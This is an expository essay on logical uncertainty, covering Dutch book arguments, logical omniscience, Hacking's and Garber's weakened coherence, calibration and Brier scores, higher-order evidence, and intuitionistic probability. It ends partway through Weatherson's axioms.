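# Non-classical probability and calibrated belief about unproved mathematics, in theory and in AI systems

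## Degrees of belief and the problem of unproved mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. A mathematician who accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic may not know whether they imply the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A programmer may have a program's full text and not know what it will print. People in this position still hold opinions and change them in response to evidence. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe being tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture after Yitang Zhang published a bound on the gap between primes in 2014, and ask how much they should raise it.

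Standard probability theory allows a reasoner no middle degree of belief in any claim that the accepted axioms prove or refute. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed changes to the theory since at least 1950. Some proposals apply the usual rules only to the logic that the reasoner has worked out so far, while others replace the classical logic on which those rules rest. The problem is now also a practical one, because language models (AI systems that produce text) can output a confidence level with a mathematical answer, and that level may not match how often their answers are correct.

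### Credences and the rules they should obey

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1950) introduced the idea by saying that his belief that it would rain the next day was more intense than his belief that the roof above him would collapse. Good treated such comparisons as basic and did not assume at the outset that beliefs could be measured in numbers. Betting is the usual way to assign numbers to beliefs. For the philosopher Alan Hajek, a credence of 1/2 in heads corresponds to a value of 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads.

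Write P(A) for an agent's credence in the sentence A. The probability axioms for sentences are then:

1. P(A) is never less than 0.
2. P(A) = 1 whenever A is a logical truth, such as "it will rain or it will not rain".
3. If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Credences that obey these axioms are coherent. Someone who gives 1/6 to each face of a die must give 1/3 to "five or six" and 5/6 to "not six". The axioms also imply that if A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). B is true either when A is true or when B is true without A. These cases exclude each other, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and the last term cannot be negative. On the die, "six" entails "even", and 1/6 is less than 1/2.

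The axioms apply to credences held at a single time, and conditionalisation is the standard rule for changing them. When an agent learns E and nothing more, she replaces her credence in each H with her earlier credence in H given E, which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). Suppose that in the morning she has credence 0.2 that the evening forecast will predict rain, and credence 0.1 that it will predict rain and rain will then fall. Her credence in rain given a forecast of rain is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, and this becomes her credence in rain if she hears that forecast.

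One long-standing argument for obeying these rules, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, uses the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together guarantee her a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. An agent has a credence of 0.51 in S and also 0.51 in not-S, so she will pay 51 cents for a one-dollar bet on each. She pays $1.02 in total and exactly one bet pays out, so she loses two cents whether or not S is true.

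A similar argument, with the bets spread over time, supports conditionalisation. The figures in Talbott's (2008) *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* fit the rain example. Suppose that on hearing the forecast predict rain the agent will move to 0.6 instead of 0.5, and that a bookie knows this. He sells her, for 2 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if the forecast predicts rain. He also buys from her, for 50 cents, a one-dollar bet on rain that both sides will cancel if the forecast does not predict it. Both prices are fair by her credences that morning. If the forecast does not predict rain, she has lost her 2 cents. If it does, she is 8 cents up on the first bet, and the bookie now sells her a one-dollar bet on rain at her new price of 60 cents. Her two bets on rain cancel out, but she sold one for 50 cents and bought the other for 60, so she loses 10 cents on them and is again 2 cents down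 overall.

### A coin and a computation

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows the program can be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, which she can resolve only by looking at the coin. She can also be unsure because she has not had time to work out what the program does. In their example, the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and she can find the answer by thinking for long enough, without any new observation.

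Most real reasoners face a mixture of the two. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast a player who can hold an entire video game in his head with an agent who is part of the world she reasons about. The player may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given deterministic game responds to a given input. The agent is smaller than her world, so she can also be unsure how a given deterministic world would respond. Demski and Garrabrant list combining logic with probability among the major open problems for a theory of such agents.

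The probability axioms rule out the second kind of uncertainty. Let D be the claim "the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd", and suppose a coherent agent is certain of the axioms of arithmetic.

1. Suppose that D is true. Then a finite calculation establishes it, and every line of the calculation follows from the axioms of arithmetic. The calculation draws on only finitely many of them. Call their conjunction A.
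2. A therefore entails D.
3. Credence cannot fall along an entailment, so P(A) ≤ P(D).
4. The agent is certain of each axiom in A, so P(A) = 1, and hence P(D) = 1.

If D is false, the same steps applied to "not D" give P(D) = 0. The argument does not require the agent to have done the calculation. It also does not depend much on her being certain of arithmetic. If she gives A only 0.9 and D is true, she must still give D at least 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues make the comparison that a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of a true claim about a remote digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. This condition is called logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of what one is certain of.

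Someone who has not run the calculation will naturally give D a credence of 0.5, since five of the ten digits are odd. Suppose that she will buy or sell a one-dollar bet on D at 50 cents. Anyone who has computed the digit can take 50 cents from her. If the digit is odd, he buys the bet and collects a dollar; if it is even, he sells her the bet and pays nothing. Her loss is guaranteed in the strict sense, because the digit could not have been different. A cheat who had peeked at a coin could also win 50 cents from her, but his bet would not be a Dutch book, because the coin could have landed the other way. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that, on de Finetti's version of the argument, a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks to make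 a Dutch book against her.

It is less clear that the loss shows the agent with credence 0.5 in D to be irrational. The agent with two credences of 0.51 could find her mistake by adding them up, but this agent would have to carry out a long calculation to tell which side of the bet is the bad one. She is in much the same position as the person betting against the cheat, whom few would call irrational for not having seen the coin.

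### How Good and Savage put the difficulty

Good discussed the problem in a short section of his book. Theorems of his system imply that P(E) is 1 or 0 if E is a mathematical proposition of a type that is either provable or disprovable. His example was the claim that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. Nobody had calculated the figure, and he thought it natural, at least for betting, to put the probability at about 1/10. But his own theory, "in common with most other theories, forces us to reject this judgment".

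Good thought this problem mattered in practice. He observed that applied mathematicians and chess players often save time by assuming a theorem just because they think it very likely. For example, they take a term of a convergent sequence to be close to the limit because the last three terms lie close together. He suggested weakening one axiom so that two propositions must receive equal probability only once the reasoner has seen that they are equivalent.

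The statistician L. J. Savage returned to pi in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) to discuss the cost of thinking. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute that digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. In the one-dollar bet on D, knowing the digit is worth 50 cents to someone free to take either side, which is too little to justify an hour's arithmetic. Savage asked whether the theory could make allowance for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would entail paradox. There is some reason to fear paradox, since deciding whether a calculation is worth doing is another calculation that takes effort. Ian Hacking, who opens his own paper on the subject with Savage's words, considered the problem entirely general, one about logical consequence as such, with the digit of pi as just one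 instance.

### Doubts about logic, and two senses of "dogmatism"

Good added that his weaker axiom should have some appeal to intuitionists, mathematicians who take the truth of a statement to mean that there is a proof of it. They do not accept as a general law the principle of excluded middle, which says that every statement of the form "p or not p" is true. Someone who wonders whether they are right is uncertain about which logic is correct, which is different from logical uncertainty. A finite calculation would decide the digit claim D, so intuitionists accept "D or not D" just as classical mathematicians do, and both can be equally unsure whether D is true. They disagree about applying excluded middle to a claim such as "a run of a hundred consecutive sevens occurs somewhere in pi". If there is no such run, no finite search through the digits will show this, and an intuitionist will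 not assert that the run either occurs or does not until somebody has a method for deciding which. A person can be sure of classical logic and still have no idea whether D is true. A theory that lets the probability of "p or not p" fall below 1 may therefore not help that person, even though it allows more doubt.

"Dogmatism" can also mislead, because two separate debates use the word. Dogmatism about perception is the view that an appearance that p can justify belief in p without prior justification for trusting appearances. For example, a wall that looks red can give someone reason to believe that it is red, even if she has never checked her eyesight. In work on logical uncertainty, Garrabrant and colleagues require *non-dogmatism* of a good reasoner, meaning that her credences should not stay at 0 or 1 on claims that have neither a proof nor a disproof. This extends Cromwell's law, the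 statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to keep extreme probabilities for what is logically true or false. If P(H) is 0, then P(H and E) is 0 for every E, so conditionalisation can never raise the probability of H above 0, however strong the evidence.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Coherence concerns how credences fit with one another, while calibration concerns how they compare with the facts. Credences are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that claims given 70% are true about 70% of the time. A reasoner is a poor guide if the claims she gives 30% turn out true 80% of the time, an example from Garrabrant and colleagues.

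A forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing true claims from false ones, so calibration is not enough. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is more demanding. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25. In the table, two forecasters judge the same five claims, of which three are true.

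| Claim | Outcome | Forecaster who states the base rate | Squared error | Forecaster who tells claims apart | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | true | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 3 | true | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 4 | false | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 5 | false | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | 0.24 | | 0.062 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since she gave each of five claims a 60% probability and three were true, but her forecasts don't distinguish the true claims from the false ones. The second forecaster's score is about a quarter of the first's. Five forecasts are too few to judge her calibration, because she used each probability only once.

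The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to misreport her credence. If her credence is p and she states q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its derivative in q is 2(q − p), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when q = p. Incoherence also worsens the score. The agent with credence 0.51 in both S and not-S gets squared errors of 0.2401 and 0.2601, a total of 0.5002, whichever of the two is true. With credence 0.5 in each, her total would have been 0.5.

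Suppose a reasoner must judge ten thousand claims like D, each about the parity of a different remote digit of pi, and about half of the digits are odd. If she gives every claim 0.5, she is calibrated and scores 0.25. Someone who has computed all the digits gives each claim 1 or 0, is also calibrated, and scores 0. To expect a score better than 0.25, the first reasoner must either compute digits or find a pattern in them that is quicker to use than the computation.

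## Limiting coherence to what the reasoner has worked out

The agent who offers even odds on the digit claim D is certain to lose only to someone who has done a calculation she has not. Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) keeps the Dutch book as a test of rationality but does not allow the bookmaker to know more than the agent, even about logic. Her credences then fail the test only if her own knowledge is enough to show that they guarantee a loss.

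### Hacking and personal possibility

Hacking made a small change to the usual probability axioms. As Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, those axioms can be stated in terms of logical possibility, which Hacking replaced with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for someone unless she knows that it is false. The changed axioms therefore require her to be certain of A only if she knows A, and require her credence in "A or B" to equal the sum of her credences in A and B only if she knows that A and B cannot both be true.

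Hacking used "know" in a narrow sense, in which people do not automatically know what follows from the things they know. Someone may know p, know that p implies q, and know modus ponens, the rule for inferring q from those two premises, but still not know q because she has never put the premises together. The proposal depends on this narrow sense because some complete systems of logic have modus ponens as their only rule. If people always knew whatever followed by modus ponens from what they knew, anyone who knew the axioms of such a system would know all its theorems. Hacking also attached credences to sentences rather than to the propositions they express. Many philosophers hold that logically equivalent sentences express the same proposition. On that view, if credences attached to propositions, nobody could be sure of "p or not p" and unsure of some long and unfamiliar tautology.

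For example, let S be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7, and let D be the claim that this digit is odd. S entails D, but a child may not yet have learned which numbers are odd. All four combinations of truth and falsity for S and D are then personally possible for her, and any pair of credences is acceptable, even 0.3 in S and 0.2 in D. When she learns that 7 is odd, the combination with S true and D false is ruled out, and her credence in S may no longer exceed her credence in D. The bookmaker may now use the same fact. If she keeps her old credences, he sells her a one-dollar bet on S for 30 cents and buys one on D from her for 20 cents, so she starts 10 cents down. If the digit is a 7, she wins a dollar and pays a dollar. If it is even, no more money changes hands. Any other odd digit costs her a further dollar, so she loses at least 10 cents in every case.

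Now take an adult who knows which numbers are odd but has not computed the digit. Both D and "not D" are personally possible for her. She knows that exactly one is true, so her credences in them must add up to 1. A credence of 0.5 in each meets this requirement, and no qualified bookmaker can exploit it. If she then calculates the digit and finds that it is odd, "not D" is no longer personally possible and her credence in D must be 1. If she still offered the bet at 50 cents, a bookmaker who knew only what she knew could take her money.

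On this account, ignorance of logic and ignorance of fact have the same standing. Eells finds it plausible that people should sometimes investigate mathematics empirically, and gives blackjack as an example. Because the dealer follows a fixed strategy, which of several strategies does best against him is a mathematical question. It is too hard to settle by proof, so people have answered it by simulating many hands on a computer.

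Eells nevertheless thinks that Hacking asks too little of a rational person. If an agent has not noticed that her credences are incoherent, neither has a bookmaker who knows no more than she does, so someone who never checks will always pass Hacking's test. This objection fits Hacking's betting argument better than it fits his axioms. An agent with a credence of 0.51 in a sentence and 0.51 in its negation knows that exactly one of the two is true, so she breaks the axioms even if she has never added the numbers. A bookmaker who had not added them either would not realise that he could profit from her. The axioms are thus a little stricter than the argument for them, but they still do not require an agent to look for logical connections, however obvious.

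### The problem of old evidence

The next proposal came out of a dispute about evidence in science. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians, who treat learning from evidence as conditionalisation, cannot explain how a new theory gains support from facts already known. Copernicus argued for his theory from observations made over many centuries, and Newton used laws of planetary motion that Kepler had established. In Glymour's best-known example, astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's perihelion, the point on its orbit nearest the Sun, was shifting in a way they could not explain. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity on the ground that it explained this anomaly.

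Let h be general relativity and e the anomaly. By 1915 physicists were certain of e, so P(e) = 1. Then P(h and e) is the same as P(h), and

P(h given e) = P(h and e) / P(e) = P(h) / 1 = P(h).

Conditionalising on e leaves the credence in h unchanged. If evidence supports a theory only by raising its probability, Mercury's orbit gave Einstein's theory no support.

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber divides the puzzle in two. The first part is how an old fact could have raised Einstein's confidence in 1915. The second is why physicists still count the anomaly as good evidence for relativity, although thinking about it no longer makes any of them more confident. For the second, Garber suggests asking how much the fact would raise a person's credence if she had not already known it. Eells doubts that this question always has an answer,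 because in some cases nobody would have thought of the theory without the evidence, and in others the person might not be alive if she had not known it.

Eells prefers to say that E is evidence for a theory T, for a given person, if learning E once raised her credence in T. On this definition, whether E is evidence for T can depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose that her initial credence in T is 0.5, and that it would be 0.7 given E, 0.9 given F, and 0.8 given both. E counts in favour of T if she learns it first, but against T if she learns F first, because E then lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.8. Eells reports a suggestion from Brian Skyrms that removes this dependence by comparing her final credence of 0.8 with the credence that her initial opinions would support on all the evidence except E. That credence is 0.9, so E counts against T in either order.

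None of this explains the rise in Einstein's own confidence. To explain it, Garber points to what Einstein did not know at the outset. If a physicist builds a theory to fit some fact, and knows from the start that it does, then the fit is already part of his reason for the credence he first gives the theory and cannot raise it later. The puzzle arises when he reaches the theory on other grounds and discovers only afterwards that it entails the old fact. A logically omniscient physicist could never make such a discovery, because he would see everything that a theory entails as soon as he considered it.

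Garber concludes that assuming logical omniscience harms the Bayesian account of learning from experience, because Bayesians cannot explain a central kind of scientific argument without explaining how people learn logical facts. Bayesians had generally accepted the assumption as a harmless idealisation. Garber also finds it absurd to treat ignorance of logical facts differently from ignorance of empirical facts. In his view, a person who does not know the smallest prime above one million is no more irrational than one who does not know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

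### Giving an entailment a credence of its own

Garber considers two ways an agent might respond to discovering that h entails e. The first, which he traces to later papers by I. J. Good, is to set her credence in e given h to 1 and then adjust her other credences until they are coherent again. This leaves open whether her credence in h should go up, go down or stay the same. It also does not help with Mercury, where e was already certain, because her credence in e given h was then already 1 and there is nothing to adjust.

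The second way is to conditionalise on the entailment itself, as one would on an observation. This has an effect only if the agent's initial credence in "h entails e" lies between 0 and 1, which coherence seems to forbid. Garber answers that coherence depends on which states of the world one takes into account. Some Bayesians imagine a scientific robot whose language can express every hypothesis and every piece of evidence, and whose possible states are all the logically possible ones. Garber's more modest comparison is with a pocket calculator, into which the scientist enters only the sentences that matter for her present problem. She enters each of them, including h, e and "h entails e", as an atomic sentence, meaning that its inner structure plays no part in the calculation.

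Three atomic sentences can be true or false in eight combinations, which are the states of the world for this problem. Credences are coherent if no set of bets loses money in all eight. Since "h entails e" is false in four of them, a credence below 1 in it no longer guarantees a loss. Hacking had limited what the bookmaker may know. Garber, who describes his solution as very much in the spirit of Hacking's, gets a similar result by enlarging the set of cases in which the bets must lose for credences to count as incoherent.

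So far nothing connects "h entails e" with its meaning. It might as well be a sentence about the weather. Garber therefore adds a constraint that corresponds to modus ponens. Writing h ⊢ e for "h entails e", he requires that

P(h and e and h ⊢ e) = P(h and h ⊢ e).

This constraint gives a credence of 0 to the state in which h is true, h entails e, and e is false. It follows, for example, that an agent who is certain that h entails e must also be certain that if h is true then e is true. Garber proves that an agent can obey the constraint without being logically omniscient. The agent can have a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in every such entailment, except one from a tautology to a contradiction, which must get 0.

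Garber illustrates the effect on a theory with a numerical example, which one can read as the opinions of a physicist in 1915. She is certain of the anomaly e, so she gives credence 0 to the four states in which e is false. The table shows her credences in the other four states before and after she learns that h entails e.

| State, with e true | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| h is true and entails e | 0.3 | 0.75 |
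| h is true and does not entail e | 0.1 | 0 |
| h is false and entails e | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| h is false and does not entail e | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total credence in h | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Her credence in the entailment was 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4. Conditionalising removes the two states without the entailment and divides her credences in the other two by 0.4, so her credence in general relativity rises from 0.4 to 0.75. If she had found that the theory did not entail the anomaly, her credence in the theory would have fallen to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

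The credence in h rises exactly when the agent thinks the entailment is more likely if h is true than if h is false. In the example, these probabilities are 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17. It is natural to think this about a theory of gravity and a planet's orbit, since a true theory ought to get the orbit right and a false one could easily get it wrong. It is less natural in other cases. Garber mentions a hypothesis in biology that turns out to entail Kepler's laws, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey imagined a theory of acupuncture that implies the correct value for the effect of gravity on light. Such a theory probably implies everything, which would make it inconsistent, so the discovery should make people trust it less.

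Garber did not check the historical record to see whether Einstein's opinions fit his analysis, though he reports that Glymour, in discussion, thought they did. Glymour accepted that what matters is discovering a connection between theory and evidence. He thought the interesting task was to describe that connection, and that the resulting change in credence was the least interesting part.

Garber's method also applies to the digit of pi. Let A be the conjunction of the arithmetic axioms needed for the calculation, and let the agent be certain of A. The modus ponens constraint then implies that her credence in D is at least her credence in A ⊢ D, and that her credence in "not D" is at least her credence in A ⊢ not D. Suppose she is sure that the axioms settle the question but can't tell which way. Her credences in the two entailments add up to 1, and so do her credences in D and "not D", so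 her credence in D must equal her credence in A ⊢ D, and likewise for "not D". If she gives 0.5 to A ⊢ D, she gives 0.5 to D. When the calculation shows that the digit is odd, she conditionalises on A ⊢ D and her credence in D becomes 1.

### Where to draw the line

Garber's agents must still be certain of every tautology in their own language, meaning every compound sentence that is true whatever truth values its atomic parts have. Eells argues that this is both too strict and too lax. An agent must be certain of a tautology with a hundred different atomic sentences, even though its truth table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which is more than 10³⁰. Yet she may doubt that everything red is red, because the truth of that sentence depends on the word "everything", which the simple language does not analyse, so the sentence counts as atomic. In a richer language that does analyse "everything", she would still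 have to be certain of some very hard truths and could still doubt some very easy ones.

The problem also affects the treatment of old evidence. Suppose that a theory T entails the evidence E through a long derivation that uses only "and", "or" and "not". The agent treats T and E as atomic sentences, so she may be unsure whether T entails E. But her language also contains compound sentences A and B with the same forms that T and E have when written out in full, and she must be certain of "if A then B". Anyone who can see that A entails B ought to see that T entails E. Garber had replied to a similar worry by distinguishing truth from validity, so that an agent could be sure that "if A then B" is true while doubting that it is true as a matter of logic. Eells asks how she could have become certain of its truth. A reliable friend might assure her that one complicated tautology is true, but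 could hardly do so for all of them.

Eells concludes that the boundary should depend on difficulty. A rational person should recognise simple logical facts but may miss complicated ones, and perhaps she is more rational the more complicated a fact has to be before she misses it. He did not try to construct the measure of complexity this would require. Logical induction, a much later theory, does something comparable by limiting the computing time of those who bet against the reasoner.

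A separate weakness is that Garber had shown only that learning an entailment can raise the credence in a theory. In the same year, Jeffrey looked for conditions under which it must. Eells gives a simplified version of his result. The agent is certain of E, gives T a credence above 0 and obeys Garber's constraint. She is uncertain whether T entails E and whether it entails "not E", but she is sure that it does not entail both. Finally, her credence in T would not fall if she learned that T entails one or the other without learning which. T cannot be true if it entails something false, so her credence in T given that it entails "not E" is 0. Her credence in T given that it entails one or the other is therefore a weighted average of 0 and her credence in T given that it entails E. Since this average is at least as high as her present credence in T, which is above 0, her credence in T given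 that it entails E must be higher still.

Eells objects to the last condition. If the agent thinks that T is equally likely to entail E and "not E", the average cannot be more than 0.5, so the condition fails whenever her credence in T is already above that. Suppose her credence in T is 0.6, she gives a credence of 0.1 to each entailment, and she would raise her credence in T to 0.9 on learning that T entails E. Learning only that T entails one or the other would lower her credence in T to 0.45, so Jeffrey's condition fails, even though learning that T entails E would strongly support T. Eells describes an investigator of this kind, who suspects that Einstein's equations have precise consequences for Mercury's orbit, doubts that they will match the observations, and then finds that they do. He concludes that no general condition will pick out all the right cases, and that philosophers should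 study actual episodes in light of the beliefs scientists held at the time.

### Which credence to have before the proof

Hacking and Garber both allow a person who hasn't computed the digit to have a credence of 0.5 in D, but they also allow 0.9 or 0.01. They require only that the person's credences in D and "not D" add up to 1.

Even when the reasoner knows more, coherence can leave her a wide choice of credences. Take again the ten thousand claims about the parity of remote digits, and suppose she is certain that exactly half of them are true. Once she sees the connection, coherence requires her credences to average 0.5, but she may still give 0.9 to the first five thousand claims and 0.1 to the rest. If half the claims in each group are true, her Brier score is (0.01 + 0.81)/2, or 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 she would get by giving every claim 0.5. Neither Hacking's axioms nor Garber's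 constraint rules out these credences, even though she knows nothing that favours the first group.

The Mercury example has the same freedom. Garber's proof uses an adjustable number, and the rise to 0.75 results from one choice of it. If the physicist is still certain of the anomaly, with a credence of 0.4 in general relativity and 0.4 in the entailment, her credence that the theory is true and entails the anomaly can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. When she learns the entailment, she divides that credence by 0.4, so her new credence in the theory can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

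A Bayesian can reply that the ordinary theory is just as permissive about rain, because coherence does not tell a forecaster what credence to start with. Eells himself, quoting the philosopher Charles Chihara, treats initial credences as a kind of summary of hunches, half-remembered facts and sources of varying reliability. This is a fair defence of Garber's account of science, which aimed to show that scientists' changes of mind can be rational, but it gives little help to someone deciding how confident to be in an unproved conjecture.

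### Would an ideal reasoner be certain of all logic?

Some philosophers accept the points above about ordinary people but still regard logical omniscience as the ideal. They think an agent who gives 0.5 to D is excused by her limited time and memory, but that a reasoner without those limits would be certain of every logical truth, and that anything less is a defect. Skipper argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* that even a reasoner who never makes a mistake should sometimes be uncertain about logic.

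His argument relies on a case he adapts from David Christensen. Dr Smart, a brilliant logician, has written down a flawless proof of a logical truth L. She then learns that someone slipped her a drug that has no noticeable effects but probably impaired her reasoning while she was working on the proof. This news is higher-order evidence, which means that it bears on whether her confidence in L is reasonable but not directly on L.

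Suppose first that Dr Smart is fallible, as everyone is. If she remains certain of L, she is in effect assuming that the news is misleading and that the drug left her reasoning intact, though she has no independent reason to think she is immune. Skipper calls this attitude dogmatic, in a sense unrelated to dogmatism about perception, and concludes that she should lower her credence. For example, if there is a 90% chance that the drug affected her, and drugged logicians reach true conclusions half the time, her credence in L should be about 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55.

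Now suppose she is infallible. Her evidence about the drug is the same and just as strong, although this time it is certain to mislead. She could dismiss it if she were rationally certain of her infallibility. But whether someone's mind works reliably is an empirical question, and a perfectly rational person can be unsure about empirical questions. So the infallible Dr Smart should also lower her credence in L, and a perfectly rational agent is not always certain of a logical truth. Skipper assumes that beliefs should follow the evidence and that higher-order evidence can affect what one ought to believe. Several philosophers, including Michael Titelbaum and Brian Weatherson, deny the second assumption, and his argument does not address them.

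The case is also awkward for Garber's model of learning. His agent learns an entailment by conditionalising on it, which raises her credence in it to 1, and conditionalising on news about drugs cannot then lower it. Hacking, by contrast, can hold that Dr Smart no longer knows L, which makes "not L" personally possible for her again. But his axioms concern credences at a single time and do not determine which credence in L she should return to.

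#### Smithies on what justifies the ideal agent

Declan Smithies, as Skipper reports him, agrees about fallible agents but disagrees about ideal ones. He distinguishes having a justification for a belief from holding the belief in a justified way. Skipper's example is a baseball fan who has strong evidence that the Red Sox will win but believes it out of wishful thinking. The fan has a justification for his belief but does not hold it in a justified way, because he does not base it on the evidence. According to Smithies, everybody has the strongest possible justification for every logical truth. A fallible person who hears about the drug keeps that justification but cannot make proper use of it. An ideal agent still can, because she is perfectly sensitive to logical facts. On his view, Dr Smart should conclude that she probably reasoned badly on this occasion and remain certain of L.

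Skipper has two replies. The first is that if a person has a justification for a belief, she should be able, at least in principle, to hold the belief in a justified way. The baseball fan could do so by attending to his evidence. On Smithies's view, a fallible logician who hears about the drug has the best possible justification for L but cannot use it, because of her evidence and not because of any flaw in her thinking. Skipper admits that the principle may have exceptions, such as a belief that would become false if anyone formed it, so the reply mainly shows that Smithies owes an explanation.

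The second reply concerns luck. An agent who thinks her proof is probably flawed, but its conclusion certainly true, must think she has probably reached the truth by accident. Skipper then imagines a long series of such cases. If flawed proofs lead to true conclusions half the time, the chance that twenty flawed proofs will all do so is less than one in a million, but Dr Smart would have to believe she had been lucky in roughly this way again and again. Smithies could answer that her certainty always came from her sensitivity to the logical facts rather than from the written proofs, but the drug is evidence against that sensitivity too. Skipper grants that some philosophers think a person can rationally regard herself as lucky to be rational, and he does not expect his appeal to luck to persuade everyone.

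#### Christensen on ideals that conflict

Christensen responds to his own example differently, suggesting that Dr Smart faces ideals she cannot satisfy together. She should be certain of logical truths, she should believe what her evidence supports, and her beliefs should agree with her opinion of what she ought to believe. The first ideal requires her to believe L. Given the drug, the second requires her to believe that she ought not to believe L. If she does both, she violates the third, because she holds a belief she thinks she ought not to hold. On this view, logical omniscience remains an ideal even when she has good reason to depart from it.

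Skipper objects that this conflicts with two attractive principles taken together. The first is that nobody can be required to do something logically impossible. The second is that a person who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both. Dr Smart can meet any one of the three requirements, but the second principle combines them into a single requirement that nobody could meet. Christensen can escape the objection by rejecting either principle. Some philosophers have doubted the second because duties can conflict, and Skipper does not try to defend it.

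His other objection is stronger, because it draws on the judgment that made the example interesting. Most people who find the case compelling think that Dr Smart should lower her credence in L. Christensen's view does not imply this, because it does not settle which of the three ideals should give way. One could add a rule that logical omniscience yields to the other two in such cases. But then Dr Smart does what she should when she becomes uncertain of L, and it is hard to say in what sense she still falls short of perfect rationality. Skipper thinks that the amended view would differ from his own in little more than name.

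The ideal could instead be restricted to agents with no evidence about their own reliability, whom David Chalmers calls insulated. They never hear about drugs, so nothing seems to prevent them from being certain. Skipper argues that even they should have some doubt, because no one can become certain through pure reflection that her own mind works without error, and a small doubt about one's reasoning should carry over to its results. He tentatively suggests that logic governs the steps people take in reasoning, not the credences they end up with. On that view, someone who gets the parity of the 87,653rd digit right through two arithmetical slips that happen to cancel has reasoned badly, while someone who calculates the digit correctly, learns about the drug and lowers her credence in D to 0.6 may have done nothing wrong.

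## Probability built on intuitionistic logic

Hacking and Garber kept classical logic but did not require agents to know all of it. Another approach is to change the logic. The probability axioms require certainty of every logical truth, so a logic with fewer logical truths requires certainty of fewer sentences. *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (Weatherson, 2003) develops this idea for intuitionistic logic, where "p or not p" is not a general law. Weatherson wanted a better way to represent ignorance and was not writing specifically about mathematics. But intuitionistic logic began as an account of mathematical proof, which raises the question of whether his theory also allows doubt about unproved mathematical claims.

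### Intuitionistic logic and Kripke models

Because intuitionists equate truth with proof, they explain "or" and "not" by what a proof would require. Proving "A or B" requires a proof of A, a proof of B, or a method certain to produce one of them. Proving "not A" requires showing that any proof of A would lead to a contradiction. Nobody has proved or refuted the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. As *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic* (2026) explains, there is therefore no proof of "Goldbach's conjecture is true or it is not", and excluded middle fails. Arend Heyting, a student of intuitionism's founder, L. E. J. Brouwer, formalized this reasoning in 1930.

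In 1965 Saul Kripke described models that make the logic easier to picture. A Kripke model is a set of states of information, some of which are possible later stages of others. Each state supports certain simple sentences, and every later state goes on supporting them, so nobody forgets what she has learned. Four rules cover compound sentences:

- A state supports "A and B" if it supports A and supports B.
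- A state supports "A or B" if it supports A or supports B.
- A state supports "if A then B" if, from that state onwards, every state that supports A also supports B.
- A state supports "not A" if neither it nor any later state supports A.

An intuitionistic theorem is a sentence that every state of every model of inquiry supports. A model with three states shows that excluded middle, "p or not p", is not a theorem. Inquiry begins in state 1 and may move to state 2 or state 3, and it ends in either one. Only state 2 supports p. State 3 supports "not p" because it does not support p and has no later states. State 1 does not support p, and it does not support "not p" because inquiry may still reach state 2. It therefore does not support "p or not p".

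Double negation also behaves differently. If we remove state 3, state 1 can lead only to state 2. No state then supports "not p", so state 1 supports "not not p", but it still does not support p. Intuitionists accept the inference from p to "not not p" but reject the reverse inference.

### Weatherson's four axioms

Weatherson defines probability functions for any logic that has "and" and "or". Such a function assigns each sentence a number from 0 to 1 and obeys four axioms:

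- P0: Pr(A) = 0 if A is a logical falsehood, meaning a sentence that entails every other.
- P1: Pr(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
- P2: If A entails B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).
- P3: Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B).

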